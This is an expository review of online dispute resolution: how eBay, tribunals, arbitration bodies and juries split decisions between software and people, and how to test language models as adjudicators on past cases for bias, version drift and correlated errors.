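# Combining algorithmic and human decision-makers in online dispute resolution: the evidence

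## How online dispute resolution divides work between software and people

Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling a dispute through a website or app, from filing to outcome. The parties may negotiate with each other or try to reach an agreement with the help of a neutral mediator. If they still cannot agree, a person, a panel or a program decides for them. The cases tend to be small and numerous, such as disputes over missing goods or unpaid bills, and a lawyer would often cost more than the sum at stake.

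The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) issued non-binding Technical Notes on online dispute resolution in 2016. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution*, they assume that the whole procedure runs online through a platform, starting with negotiation, then moving to settlement talks with a neutral third party, and then to a final stage if the talks fail. In slides on UNCITRAL's site, Dennis labels that final stage "arbitration" but puts the word in brackets. This is consistent with UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026), which says that governments never reached a consensus on consumer arbitration and that this limited what the Notes could cover.

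International guidance is least detailed on who decides a dispute. In practice, it is usually some mixture of software and people. A hybrid system is a dispute process in which software and people each do part of the work that leads to the outcome. AI adjudication is the use of an AI system to decide a dispute or draft the decision, and a person may or may not have a role in it.

### A 60-dollar parcel

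Suppose a buyer pays $60 for a second-hand lamp on eBay and the lamp never arrives. That is an ordinary sum. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) reports that purchases in non-receipt cases averaged around $75. eBay could prevent some of these complaints. *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017), an inside account by the man who built eBay's process, describes buyers who began to worry after three or four days. eBay could tell them that parcels on their route took seven days on average, and the parcel would turn up.

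Buyers have 30 calendar days after the estimated delivery date to report a missing item, according to eBay's British help page *Get help with an item that hasn't arrived*. The buyer fills in a form and ticks a box to request either a refund or the item itself. The seller then has three business days to send an update, a replacement or a refund.

Even the form shapes the dispute. Rule's team had noticed that the first message set the tone for everything after it, and that the buyer, usually the angry party, was likely to set a bad one. So the software composed her complaint from menu choices and gave her no free text box. The seller, who had a reputation to protect, got to write the first open message. (Today's form does have a field for additional information.)

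A seller who says an item arrived has to prove it. eBay Australia's *Help a buyer with an item they didn't receive* lists what counts as proof: a tracking number from an approved carrier, a scan before the latest estimated delivery date, a status of "delivered" or "attempted delivery" with the date, and an address that matches the order at least by suburb or postcode. Only orders of $750 or more need a signature. For orders under $750, eBay answers the complaint itself, without waiting for the seller, if the seller bought the postage label through eBay within the promised handling time and the carrier scanned the parcel before the latest estimated delivery date. The seller then owes no refund, even if the item is lost.

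After three business days without a solution, the buyer can ask eBay to step in, and eBay normally answers within 48 hours. If the seller has no tracking from an approved carrier, or no scan shows that the carrier accepted the parcel, eBay refunds the buyer. If the seller never replies and offers no proof of delivery, eBay may refund the buyer and recover the money from the seller. This closely resembles a default judgment, in which a court rules against a party who did not respond.

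The losing party may be able to appeal. eBay gives buyers 30 days after a case closes to do so and requires new information, such as proof that the carrier delivered to the wrong address. The first decision can miss this error because a scan at the right postcode satisfies the rule on proof even if the driver left the parcel at the wrong door. The rule is easy to apply and usually gives the right result, and an appeal lets the parties present unusual facts that it doesn't cover.

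In 2014, a Resolution Services team within eBay's customer support decided cases like this one, according to Del Duca and colleagues. eBay's current help pages use "we" throughout, so a buyer cannot tell from them whether an employee or a program compared the postcodes.

### From eBay to courts and arbitrators

The field grew out of cases like the lamp. In 1999 Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran a pilot with eBay, and a link on an obscure help page flooded his centre with disputes. The pilot became a company called SquareTrade. Over the next eight years, its mediators resolved several million disputes about eBay's buyer and seller ratings. An outside company could not handle many of the other disputes, so in 2003 eBay took the work in-house and hired Rule.

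Rule reckoned that even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have kept up with tens of millions of disputes a year, so he turned to software. He also rejected a system that only helped people to talk, because a seller accused of sending the wrong goods already has the money and can stall. The resulting design started with diagnosis of the problem, followed by negotiation and then a decision by eBay or its payment company PayPal. Either party could move the case to the next stage without the other's consent.

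Rule later co-founded Modria, which sold ODR to others. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* (2019) records that Tyler Technologies, a software company that works with courts, bought Modria in 2017. By then, court leaders in the United States were asking why a method that worked for eBay should not work for them. Utah tried it early, and the National Center for State Courts' *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020) reported that most cases finished five weeks sooner on average. Other courts closed their programmes, blaming low participation or technology that could not serve some people with disabilities or limited English, according to the Resolution Systems Institute. The European Union's platform for consumer disputes opened in 2016 and closed in 2025, also because too few people used it.

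Arbitration bodies came next. Rule now runs ODR.com, a subsidiary of the American Arbitration Association, according to Li in *How AI has supercharged dispute resolution and arbitration*.

UNCITRAL's experts sort current systems into dedicated ODR services, complaint systems inside marketplaces, and the online case systems of established arbitration and mediation bodies. They acknowledge that the line between the dedicated services and the established bodies is blurring. They worry about the independence of marketplace systems, since the company that runs the marketplace also plays an active part in the dispute. Sorting systems by owner doesn't show which steps a person takes. Sorting them by how they divide work between software and people shows this better, and there are four main types.

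### Four divisions of work

In the oldest arrangement, software guides the parties and people decide the case. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, part of the Canadian province's justice system, is an example. Before a claimant files, a free online tool called the Solution Explorer gives her legal information, which may influence what she asks for. A platform then hosts the negotiation. After that, a case manager tries to bring about a settlement, and if that fails, an independent tribunal member rules. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *The CRT Process*, the ruling is enforceable like a court order.

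In the second arrangement, software decides and people hear appeals. One example is eBay's process for unpaid items, which sellers use when the winner of an auction doesn't pay. After the seller reports the item, the buyer has seven days to answer that they have paid, will pay, or do not want to pay. The seller can end the exchange at any point and give the buyer a "strike". If a buyer gets too many strikes in too short a time, the software suspends their account automatically. Employees review the case only if the buyer appeals.

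Even on appeal, a person usually did not review the case. Rule discloses that the system granted every first appeal automatically, that buyers did not know this, and that 98 percent of appeals were first appeals. People read only second and later appeals. Rule puts these at a few thousand a year, while the 2014 article he co-wrote reports tens of thousands of human interventions in tens of millions of disputes. By either figure, people handled about one case in a thousand or fewer.

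The software applied a rule without weighing evidence about who was at fault, so "software decides" overstates its role. The rule let the seller impose a small penalty and let the buyer cancel the first one by asking. That was probably sensible, because the seller had lost only a fee, usually under 2 percent of the price, and an innocent buyer could clear his record by submitting a form. It would be a poor model for a dispute over 60 dollars, where automatically granting one side's claim would take money from the other.

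In the third arrangement, software drafts the decision and a person signs it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s AI Arbitrator takes cases that are decided on documents alone and that both sides agree to submit. It summarises each side's case and, once the parties confirm the summaries, drafts an award, which is an arbitrator's binding decision that a court can annul only on narrow grounds. A human arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the award. The parties never see the draft, according to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. The service began with construction disputes, and the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* now lists commercial disputes too.

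Finally, a panel of users can decide a dispute through a process run by software. Taobao, the Chinese marketplace, set up a public jury in 2012. Kwan, Yang and Zhang describe how ordinary users vote for the buyer or the seller, and the majority wins. Taobao's sister site for used goods, Xianyu, assembles 17 volunteers per dispute, according to the news outlet Sixth Tone. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports that Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer claims to randomly chosen jurors on a service called Kleros. People make every decision in these systems, but they have no connection or professional duty to the case, and the software controls who serves on the panel and how votes are counted.

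### Review before the decision, appeal after it

The AI Arbitrator and the unpaid-item process both involve a person, but at very different points. In human review, a person checks a proposed decision before it is issued, while in human appeal, a person reconsiders a decision already issued because a party asks.

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) argue in *How AI can learn from the law* that software should decide cases first and people should hear appeals. They write mainly about medicine but extend the proposal to dispute resolution outside the courts. Their first reason is cost, since scarce experts would see only the contested cases. They also expect appeals to bring in facts that a reviewer with the same file as the machine would never see. For example, a kidney allocation program that weighs the distance between donor and recipient may work well in general but treat a patient in Hawaii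 badly because Hawaii is so remote. Finally, they doubt that adding a person at the first stage helps at all, because research has found that human judges are less reliable than algorithms and sometimes make the combined decision worse.

A weakness of relying on appeals is that only people who know they can object and think it worth the trouble will do so. Review covers every case, even if the reviewer is tired or too trusting. Cohen and colleagues suggest free "appeal assistants", modelled on legal aid, in case only well-resourced parties appeal. But they also consider fees and penalties to discourage frivolous appeals, and these would tend to deter poorer parties. They acknowledge that almost no direct evidence compares the two designs, so their argument rests on an analogy with the courts, which is reasonable but limited.

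It also matters what the person hearing the appeal may reconsider. Some courts consider certain questions afresh but review others only for clear error. eBay's requirement of new information appears to allow even less review, since a buyer who thinks eBay misread the evidence it already had has no obvious way to say so.

### Four rates, and what they leave out

Operators describe their results with a handful of percentages that are easy to confuse. The override rate is the share of AI drafts whose outcome the human reviewer changes before issue. The appeal rate is the share of decisions that a party challenges, and the reversal rate is the share of those challenged decisions that the appeal changes. The acceptance rate is the share of outcomes that the parties take without challenge. The figures here are invented, for a system with both a reviewer and an appeal:

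| Event | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts a decision | 1,000 | |
| Reviewer changes the outcome before issue | 40 | Override rate: 40 of 1,000 = 4% |
| A party challenges the issued decision | 50 | Appeal rate: 50 of 1,000 = 5% |
| Nobody challenges it | 950 | Acceptance rate: 950 of 1,000 = 95% |
| The appeal changes the decision | 20 | Reversal rate: 20 of 50 = 40% |

A critic could correctly report that 40 percent of appeals succeed, and the operator could correctly answer that appeals changed only 2 percent of all decisions. Neither figure gives the number of wrong decisions, because nobody has reviewed the 950 that were not appealed. The table would be the same whether 5 or 95 of those were wrong. If every ruling on appeal was correct, the appeals caught 20 of 25 errors in the first case, which makes them a good safeguard, but only 20 of 115 in the second.

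The 4 percent override rate is also ambiguous, because it could result from an excellent model with a careful reviewer or a mediocre model with a reviewer who skims.

Rule's account implies that the reversal rate for unpaid-item strikes was at least 98 percent, because the system granted every first appeal. Nobody examined those strikes, so the figure does not show how many were issued in error. Reading it as an error rate would wrongly condemn the whole process.

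Uptake, or willingness to enter a process, is a separate measure that affects how the others should be interpreted. Both sides must opt in to the AI Arbitrator, so even if nearly all of them accepted its awards, the same might not be true of people who had no choice about using it.

### What silence means

Of these numbers, the acceptance rate makes an operator look best, and it depends on counting silence as consent. That is sometimes correct, as when a seller looks up the tracking, finds that the parcel never left the depot and pays the refund without complaint.

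Other people do not appeal because they do not know that they can, or cannot find out how. In *DRN-6195491*, a case before Britain's complaints body for financial services, the Financial Ombudsman Service, an eBay seller had lost both her goods and the money after a buyer's claim. She learned that she could appeal, then that she could not do it online, then that she could not appeal at all. She persisted and complained elsewhere. A count of appeals filed with eBay would not distinguish someone in her position who gave up from someone who agreed with the decision.

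The time required also discourages appeals. Rule found it hard to persuade anyone to pay a $30 fee over a $50 dispute, and having to spend an evening gathering documents deters people in a similar way. Many people who are sure they are right will not appeal over a $60 lamp. The results can therefore be arbitrary. In the unpaid-item process, buyers had their first strike removed if they filled in the form and kept it if they didn't, whether or not they had actually failed to pay.

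An operator therefore cannot rely on the parties to reveal its mistakes and depends more on the people inside the process to find them. Their involvement also has legal value. One scholar quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* questions whether American courts would enforce an award under the Federal Arbitration Act if no human signed off on it. This gives an arbitration body a reason to want a human signature even if the signer never changes the award.

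Small design features seem to affect whether the person who signs off on a decision catches mistakes. In the experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people weighed testimony with the help of an AI assessment that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, those who had given their own judgment before seeing it came closer to what the testimony supported than those who saw it first. Both groups were equally free to disagree with the AI, and only the order differed. The practical question for anyone designing or assessing a hybrid system is therefore what a human must be able to do, and when, for oversight to be more than a formality.

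## Choosing disputes for software and testing the model on past cases

A designer needs to know how the model decides disputes without human review before she can choose what a human should check. The easiest way to find out is to test it on disputes that people have already decided, before it handles any live ones. She gives the model the same file and rules that the human decision-makers had, withholds the outcome, and compares the model's decisions with theirs.

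A test on past cases should measure how often the model and the humans agree, and how often each side wins under each of them. When one side wins nearly every case, the model and the humans can agree on almost all of them and still treat the side that usually loses very differently.

### Ninety-nine claims against Lemon

This happened in a test on customer claims against Lemon, the cryptocurrency exchange that sends some disputes to Kleros's jurors. According to Kleros, a claim reaches the jurors only after Lemon's customer service has rejected it and the customer has objected. CriptoTendencias' *Lemon descentraliza la justicia en materia de consumo* describes a service mainly for claims of up to $100, in which customers upload photos, audio and video through the app and get a decision in 4 to 10 days.

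Three people from Kleros gave 99 of these claims to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Each model acted as a juror, with the same instruction files, process and decision rules as the human jurors. On Wolters Kluwer's blog, the three report that ChatGPT 5.5 found for the consumer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. They say Claude's figure was closer to the human jurors' but don't give the jurors' count, so readers can't work out how often either model matched the humans. They also describe the models as having "opposite leanings", which is too strong, since both found for Lemon in at least 85 of the 99 cases. Still, a consumer was more than four times as likely to win with Claude as with ChatGPT.

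They then ran the same 99 claims through the next version, Claude Opus 4.8. The two versions agreed on 88 cases, or 89 percent. Of the 11 decisions that changed, 10 went from the consumer to the company and one went the other way. Those figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Opus 4.8: consumer wins | Opus 4.8: Lemon wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7: consumer wins | 4 | 10 | 14 |
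| Opus 4.7: Lemon wins | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Total | 5 | 94 | 99 |

Consumer wins fell from 14 under the older version to 5 under the newer one, and 10 of the original 14 winners lost. This change is hard to see in the agreement figure because 84 of the 88 matching decisions are claims that both versions rejected. A program that rejected every claim unread would have agreed with the older version, Opus 4.7, on 85 cases, or 86 percent, so 89 percent is not impressive. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance given each version's win rate, is only about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

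The shift is probably not due to chance. If the two versions differed only by random variation, each of the 11 changed decisions would be as likely to favour the consumer as the company. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 1, in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 11) / 2¹¹, or 24 in 2,048, which gives p of about 0.012 on a sign test. A split of 9 to 2 would have given 0.065 and missed the usual 5 percent threshold. The test does not measure which version decided the cases correctly.

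The authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Federico Ast founded and runs Kleros, William George directs its research, and Robert Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros sells decisions by panels of people, and they recommend panels of models as the remedy for the problem they describe. They have released their data, so others can check the results. The sample is also unusual because Lemon had already turned down every claim in it, which makes a low rate of consumer wins less surprising.

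A designer who repeats the exercise should include more consumer wins in her sample. Among 99 cases taken at random from a pool like this one, only a handful will be consumer wins, and those are the cases in which a stricter model makes harmful errors. She could draw equal numbers of wins for each side and weight the results afterwards. She should also have separate groups of people decide some of the cases twice, since a model can't reasonably be expected to agree with humans more often than they agree with each other. A sample of 99 is also small. Even if a model made no errors in 99 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or 3,000 wrong decisions a year on a platform with 100,000 annual disputes.

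The Lemon result is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on a human reviewer. A person who reads Opus 4.8's drafts one at a time would see a series of rejections, each with a plausible reason, and would miss the drop from 14 wins to 5, which shows up only in the totals.

### Disputes with a clear record and a clear rule

The Kleros team read the models' reasoning in the cases that changed and found that the newer version was stricter about the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if the evidence is inadequate. In one case, a customer challenged a charge of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022. Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud and found for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but still required the customer to prove the claim. It also reasoned that a charge through a legitimate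 processor pointed more to a data breach at a third party than to a failure by Lemon.

The dispute over the $60 lamp that never arrived involves the same sum and the same basic difficulty, which is that one party can't prove a negative. But eBay's rules put the burden of proof on the seller, who loses without a carrier's scan. Lemon's rules evidently left room for two readings even in a small claim, because two versions of one model family applied them and put the burden on different parties. It would probably be sensible to write the burden of proof into Lemon's rules and run the 99 cases again before arguing about which version is better.

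Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, count the burden of proof among the tasks that are hard for AI, partly because some of the rules about it are unwritten. They add that extra training on legal texts doesn't help a model establish whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time. Open terms such as "reasonableness" are difficult for another reason, which is that the decision-maker has to make a choice when applying them. Linna and Linna recommend starting with simple cases and extending AI to complex ones only as methods improve. A chart in a presentation by Kleros, which has an interest in where the lines are drawn, makes a similar division. It assigns objective, simple disputes to AI, subjective, complex ones to traditional methods, and those in between to Kleros itself.

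A type of dispute suits software when the file normally contains the documents that decide it, the rules determine who loses if a document is missing, and there are enough closed cases to test the model. Non-delivery disputes meet all three conditions. A complaint that a lamp is "not as described" often fails the first two, because the file may contain only two photographs and conflicting claims about the colour.

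The file should also include the rules. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 questions to 15 models that had no access to the internet or to legal sources. On multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 percent right and the worst 57.7 percent. On written answers, no model scored above 0.45 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and only about half of the laws the models cited were the right ones. The multiple-choice test ranked the models in nearly the same order as the written one, so a designer could use it to draw up a shortlist, but its scores are a very poor guide to how reliable the drafts will be.

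### GPT models and federal judges

Closed cases are an imperfect test because nobody knows for certain that the humans decided them correctly. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran avoided this problem by using invented cases that other researchers had already given to American federal judges. Those researchers had fixed the legally correct answer in advance and could change one feature at a time.

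In the first study in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided. The defendant either showed remorse and went on to work for reconciliation or mocked the tribunal, and the precedent supplied supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. It tended to follow the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges did roughly the reverse. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while 40 percent of the judges did. Law students who had taken the same test behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

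There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so judges were free to depart from it. The trial judgment and the precedent together ran to about 200,000 words, more than GPT-4o could take in, so it worked from summaries it had written itself.

The second study is closer to everyday work. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. A passenger had suffered losses such as pain and disfigurement that a court valued at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, and the judge had only to choose which state's law applied. Judges sitting in Wyoming had a rule that told them to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Judges sitting in South Dakota had a standard that told them to apply the law of the state with the "most significant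 relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both parties lived. The experimenters also varied the place of the accident and which party deserved sympathy, for example by using a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another.

GPT-5 decided each of the eight combinations 25 times and chose the correct law in all 200 runs. The judges chose it 52 percent of the time. Posner and Saran then tried other models:

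| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule. It may have applied the law of the parties' home state regardless of its instructions. A designer who tested it only on South Dakota cases would have recorded a perfect score. This is a good reason to break test results down by type of dispute and by rule, and to include cases in which the rule leads to a surprising answer.

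The judges' overall figure of 52 percent mostly reflects how they applied the South Dakota standard. By the published counts, they followed that standard in 22 of 48 cases and the Wyoming rule in 10 of 13. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one correct answer. The legal materials let a court weigh several connections, so a judge who gave more weight to the place of the accident may have been using discretion that the law allows. The original experimenters recognised another flaw in the design. The two states differ in what their law favours as well as in whether it takes the form of a rule or a standard, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the two effects.

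Discretion doesn't explain all of the errors, though. Of the 26 South Dakota decisions that counted as wrong, 14 contained an ordinary mistake. They relied on where the parties lived by the time of the trial instead of where they lived at the time of the accident, which is what matters legally. GPT-4o made the same mistake, but GPT-5 did not.

### Whether ignoring sympathy is a merit

Lawyers call GPT-5's approach formalism because it applies the rule whatever the consequences. Legal realists reply that good judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an injustice, and that the law develops partly this way. In the accident case, judges applied the damages cap less often than the law required, possibly because they thought it unfair to a badly injured woman. A Washington Post comment, reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured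 in Washington Post*, called the war-crimes result evidence of either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or "their superior wisdom". Posner himself is wary of formalism. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

The evidence that judges respond to sympathy is weaker than this debate suggests. It comes from 31 judges and one unusual case, and the judges in the accident experiment did not respond to sympathy.

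In a dispute over a parcel, a designer mostly wants formalism. A paramedic and a drug dealer who both paid for a lamp that never arrived should both get their money back. The realists have a better point about unusual facts, where a rule that generally works well can produce a result that nobody who wrote it would defend. A model that always follows the rule will produce that result every time. Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judgment instead of trying to reproduce it. In a small-claims system, that would mean letting the human reviewer depart from the rule, because a reviewer who may only check whether the model applied it correctly adds little when the model makes no such errors.

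### Changing details that should not matter

Any designer can use the method from the sympathy experiments. The designer takes a closed case, changes one detail that should not affect the decision, and checks whether it does.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, did this on a large scale. They started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and altered one fact at a time to produce 177,100 versions, covering 65 characteristics such as the defendant's sex, wealth and ethnicity. Some of the characteristics concerned the procedure, such as the level of the court or whether the trial was broadcast online. The researchers removed cases in which the altered fact could properly affect the sentence. Then they asked 16 models to pass sentence and measured three things:

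- **Inconsistency** is how often the decision changes at all when the irrelevant detail changes. With the models set to be as predictable as possible, the average was above 15 percent.
- **Bias** is a change that runs in a consistent direction, such as longer sentences for one group. Of 15 models at that setting, 14 had more biased characteristics than chance would explain.
- **Imbalanced inaccuracy** means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another. Again, 14 of the 15 models showed it.

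A model can fail one of these tests and pass another. If the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and the model predicts 100 for men and 200 for women, it is plainly biased. But a designer who compared only the size of its errors would miss the bias, because the model is off by 50 months for both groups.

Models that came closer to the sentences judges actually imposed also tended to be more biased. Hu and colleagues think that models learn the prejudices of past judges along with their habits. A high score in tests on closed cases may therefore mean that a model has reproduced human bias. Newer and larger models were no fairer. Making the output more random reduced the number of statistically significant biases, but probably only because the added noise made them harder to detect.

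It is unclear how far these results apply to online disputes. Criminal sentencing allows far more discretion than deciding a refund, and most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and lacked the step-by-step reasoning of current systems. None of the eight models showed a sympathy effect in the accident case, but that case had only two possible answers, so a slight leaning might not have changed the result. A slight leaning can change a prison sentence by a month, and it could change an award of money in the same way. Designers whose models set amounts should therefore test whether the amounts change when they vary details that fit their own parties, such as names, spelling mistakes, or whether someone has a lawyer.

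Tests on past cases can also vary the quality of the arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used models of differing ability to write arguments for each side of a dispute, then gave identical pairs of arguments to a wide range of models acting as judges. A model that changes its decision more readily than another on the same facts gives an advantage to whoever can afford the better writer.

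Finally, the model's reasons are worth testing separately. Pawar, Apte and Girish K. (2025), in *DRAssist*, asked models to resolve car-insurance and domain-name disputes at three levels: which party was stronger overall, whether to accept each demand, and whether each argument was strong or weak. This can expose a model that picks the right winner for a bad reason or awards the wrong items. Gradoni and Magnini (2026), in *You Are Orthos*, had GPT-5.2 write two rulings in each of 45 closed disputes over social media posts, one for the user and one for the platform. One of the two authors scored the rulings from 1 to 5, with 4 meaning close to publishable. The rulings for users averaged 3.9 for persuasiveness and those for platforms 3.5. These scores are weak evidence because they came from one person, who also helped to build the system. Even so, if a model can write a respectable ruling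 for either side of the same case, a well-written draft is poor evidence that the right side won, and a reviewer who judges drafts by how convincing they are will approve many wrong ones.

### Keeping test cases out of the model's reach

A model will do well on a test if the answers were in its training data. Posner and Saran avoided published cases partly because GPT-5 might have been trained on the judgments. They also asked it to identify the source of the accident materials. It couldn't, and several times it credited them to Cass Sunstein, another law professor. A company's private files are less likely to be in the training data than published tribunal decisions.

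A designer can also leak the test answers to the model. Many systems look up similar past cases and show them to the model as guidance, and if the test cases are in that store, the model is partly copying. Stored outcomes can also strongly affect decisions on cases that aren't in the store. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports an audit of seven models that decided requests under written rules. In four of them, new decisions shifted towards the recorded outcomes of past cases, by 39 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An instruction reduced the effect for that model but didn't remove it. When the auditors gave it a search tool and reversed the outcomes in the store, its decisions moved 25 points towards the false outcomes, and they still moved about 16 points when the store held no close copies of the case being decided. The audit detected no such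 shift in the largest Claude and GPT models.

When past cases were shown without their outcomes, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after reading the facts of cases that deserved approval than after reading those of cases that deserved refusal. Possibly an ordinary request looks weak beside a strong one. Whatever the reason, past cases affect a model's decisions, so a designer should test the model with its store of past cases attached. If past decisions were too harsh on consumers, some models will be too harsh as well.

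### Fixing the version and deciding when to retest

The Lemon result makes the choice of model a question of fairness between the parties. As the Kleros paper points out, a company that knows which version favours it has a strong incentive to write that version into its terms, and customers will not know that there was a choice. The paper suggests borrowing from arbitration. Institutions could keep lists of approved models, each case record could name the model and version, and a party could challenge a model with a known leaning.

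Disclosure takes almost no effort and makes the other two possible. But a version number means little to someone with a $60 claim. The operator could more usefully publish how often each side won when it ran that version and the previous one on the same test cases.

Staying on one version of a model prevents unannounced changes only while the developer still offers that version, and developers replace models quickly. The November 2026 audit of retrieved cases already covers Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. An operator also can't assume that a newer model will be better. Newer reasoning models followed the law more closely in the accident case, but newer models were no less biased in *LLMs on Trial*. In the Lemon claims, the newer version applied its theory of proof more consistently, and customers lost more often.

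An operator should therefore rerun the closed cases whenever the model version, the instructions, the rules or the store of past cases changes, and when a new kind of dispute begins to arrive. It should also run the old version twice to see how often the results differ when nothing has changed. Posner and Saran cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models gave unstable answers to up to half of a set of identically worded legal questions. If two runs of the same version differ on 8 of 99 cases, 11 changes after an upgrade are less alarming, though it would still be alarming if 10 of the 11 went in the same direction.

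Reviewing the 11 files produced by comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 is a good use of a person's time. She can decide them without knowing which version reached which result. If she agrees with Opus 4.8 in most of them, the operator has a reason to switch to it. If she can't decide a file because the rules don't cover it, the operator needs to rewrite the rules.

### Whether a panel of models helps

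The main proposal in the Kleros paper is a tribunal of several models, or even dozens, whose individual leanings would average out. If three models each decide 80 percent of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right 89.6 percent of the time, and adding more models raises the figure further. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80 percent of the time, and the operator pays for three models with no gain in accuracy.

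Real models are much nearer to the second situation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A formula from survey statistics converts the overlap in their errors into a number of independent votes:

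effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine models counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items and the best single model on 71.8 percent, while nine independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the shortfall.

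A test on law had a result similar to that of the sentence puzzles. Manrique and colleagues found that when models got one of the Colombian multiple-choice questions wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. The vote did worse partly because it included some weak models. Choosing only strong ones might not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more alike among accurate models, and also among models from the same developer.

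The Lemon figures allow a rough check of the proposal, using ChatGPT 5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 as a hypothetical panel of three. The two Claude versions both found for the consumer in 4 cases, and ChatGPT's 3 votes for the consumer could have added at most 3 more. The panel would therefore have found for the consumer in between 4 and 7 of the 99 cases, at most half as many as Opus 4.7 did alone. Voting cancels out the models' leanings only if those leanings differ in direction. Two of these three models were strict, so whoever chose the members would have decided in advance that the panel would be strict.

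Several models can still be useful for sorting cases. A person should probably review the cases where the models disagree, since those leave the reviewer a real decision to make. But models can also agree on a wrong answer. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about 9 percent of them, so an operator that sends split decisions to a human also needs to send a random sample of the unanimous ones.

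## Getting both parties to take part and settle

Tests on closed cases assume that both parties submitted something. In a live system, one party often never takes part, and the software or human deciding the case has only the complaint to go on. Such cases close quickly and nobody contests the result, so they can look like successes in the operator's statistics.

### Sixty million disputes a year

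The e-commerce figure that courts most like to cite has this weakness. The National Center for State Courts opened its 2020 announcement on Utah's pilot by saying that online retailers settle more than 60 million disputes a year through ODR, 90 percent of them without a mediator or judge. *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?* (Vogt, 2019) gave the same numbers for large online retailers and auction sites together, citing a 2015 article in an American Bar Association magazine.

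The numbers are older than that, and they describe only eBay. The earliest source appears to be *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010), a set of slides from Rule's time as director of ODR at eBay and PayPal. One slide gives eBay's caseload as more than 60 million disputes a year, with "90% resolved entirely by software". Rule gave 60 million again in 2017, citing a 2015 BBC story. Nobody seems to have counted again in between. Del Duca and colleagues wrote in 2014 that eBay's transactions were growing by about 13 percent a year, and disputes with them. At that rate, 60 million disputes in 2010 would have become about 98 million by 2014, but Del Duca and colleagues also gave the figure as "over 60 million".

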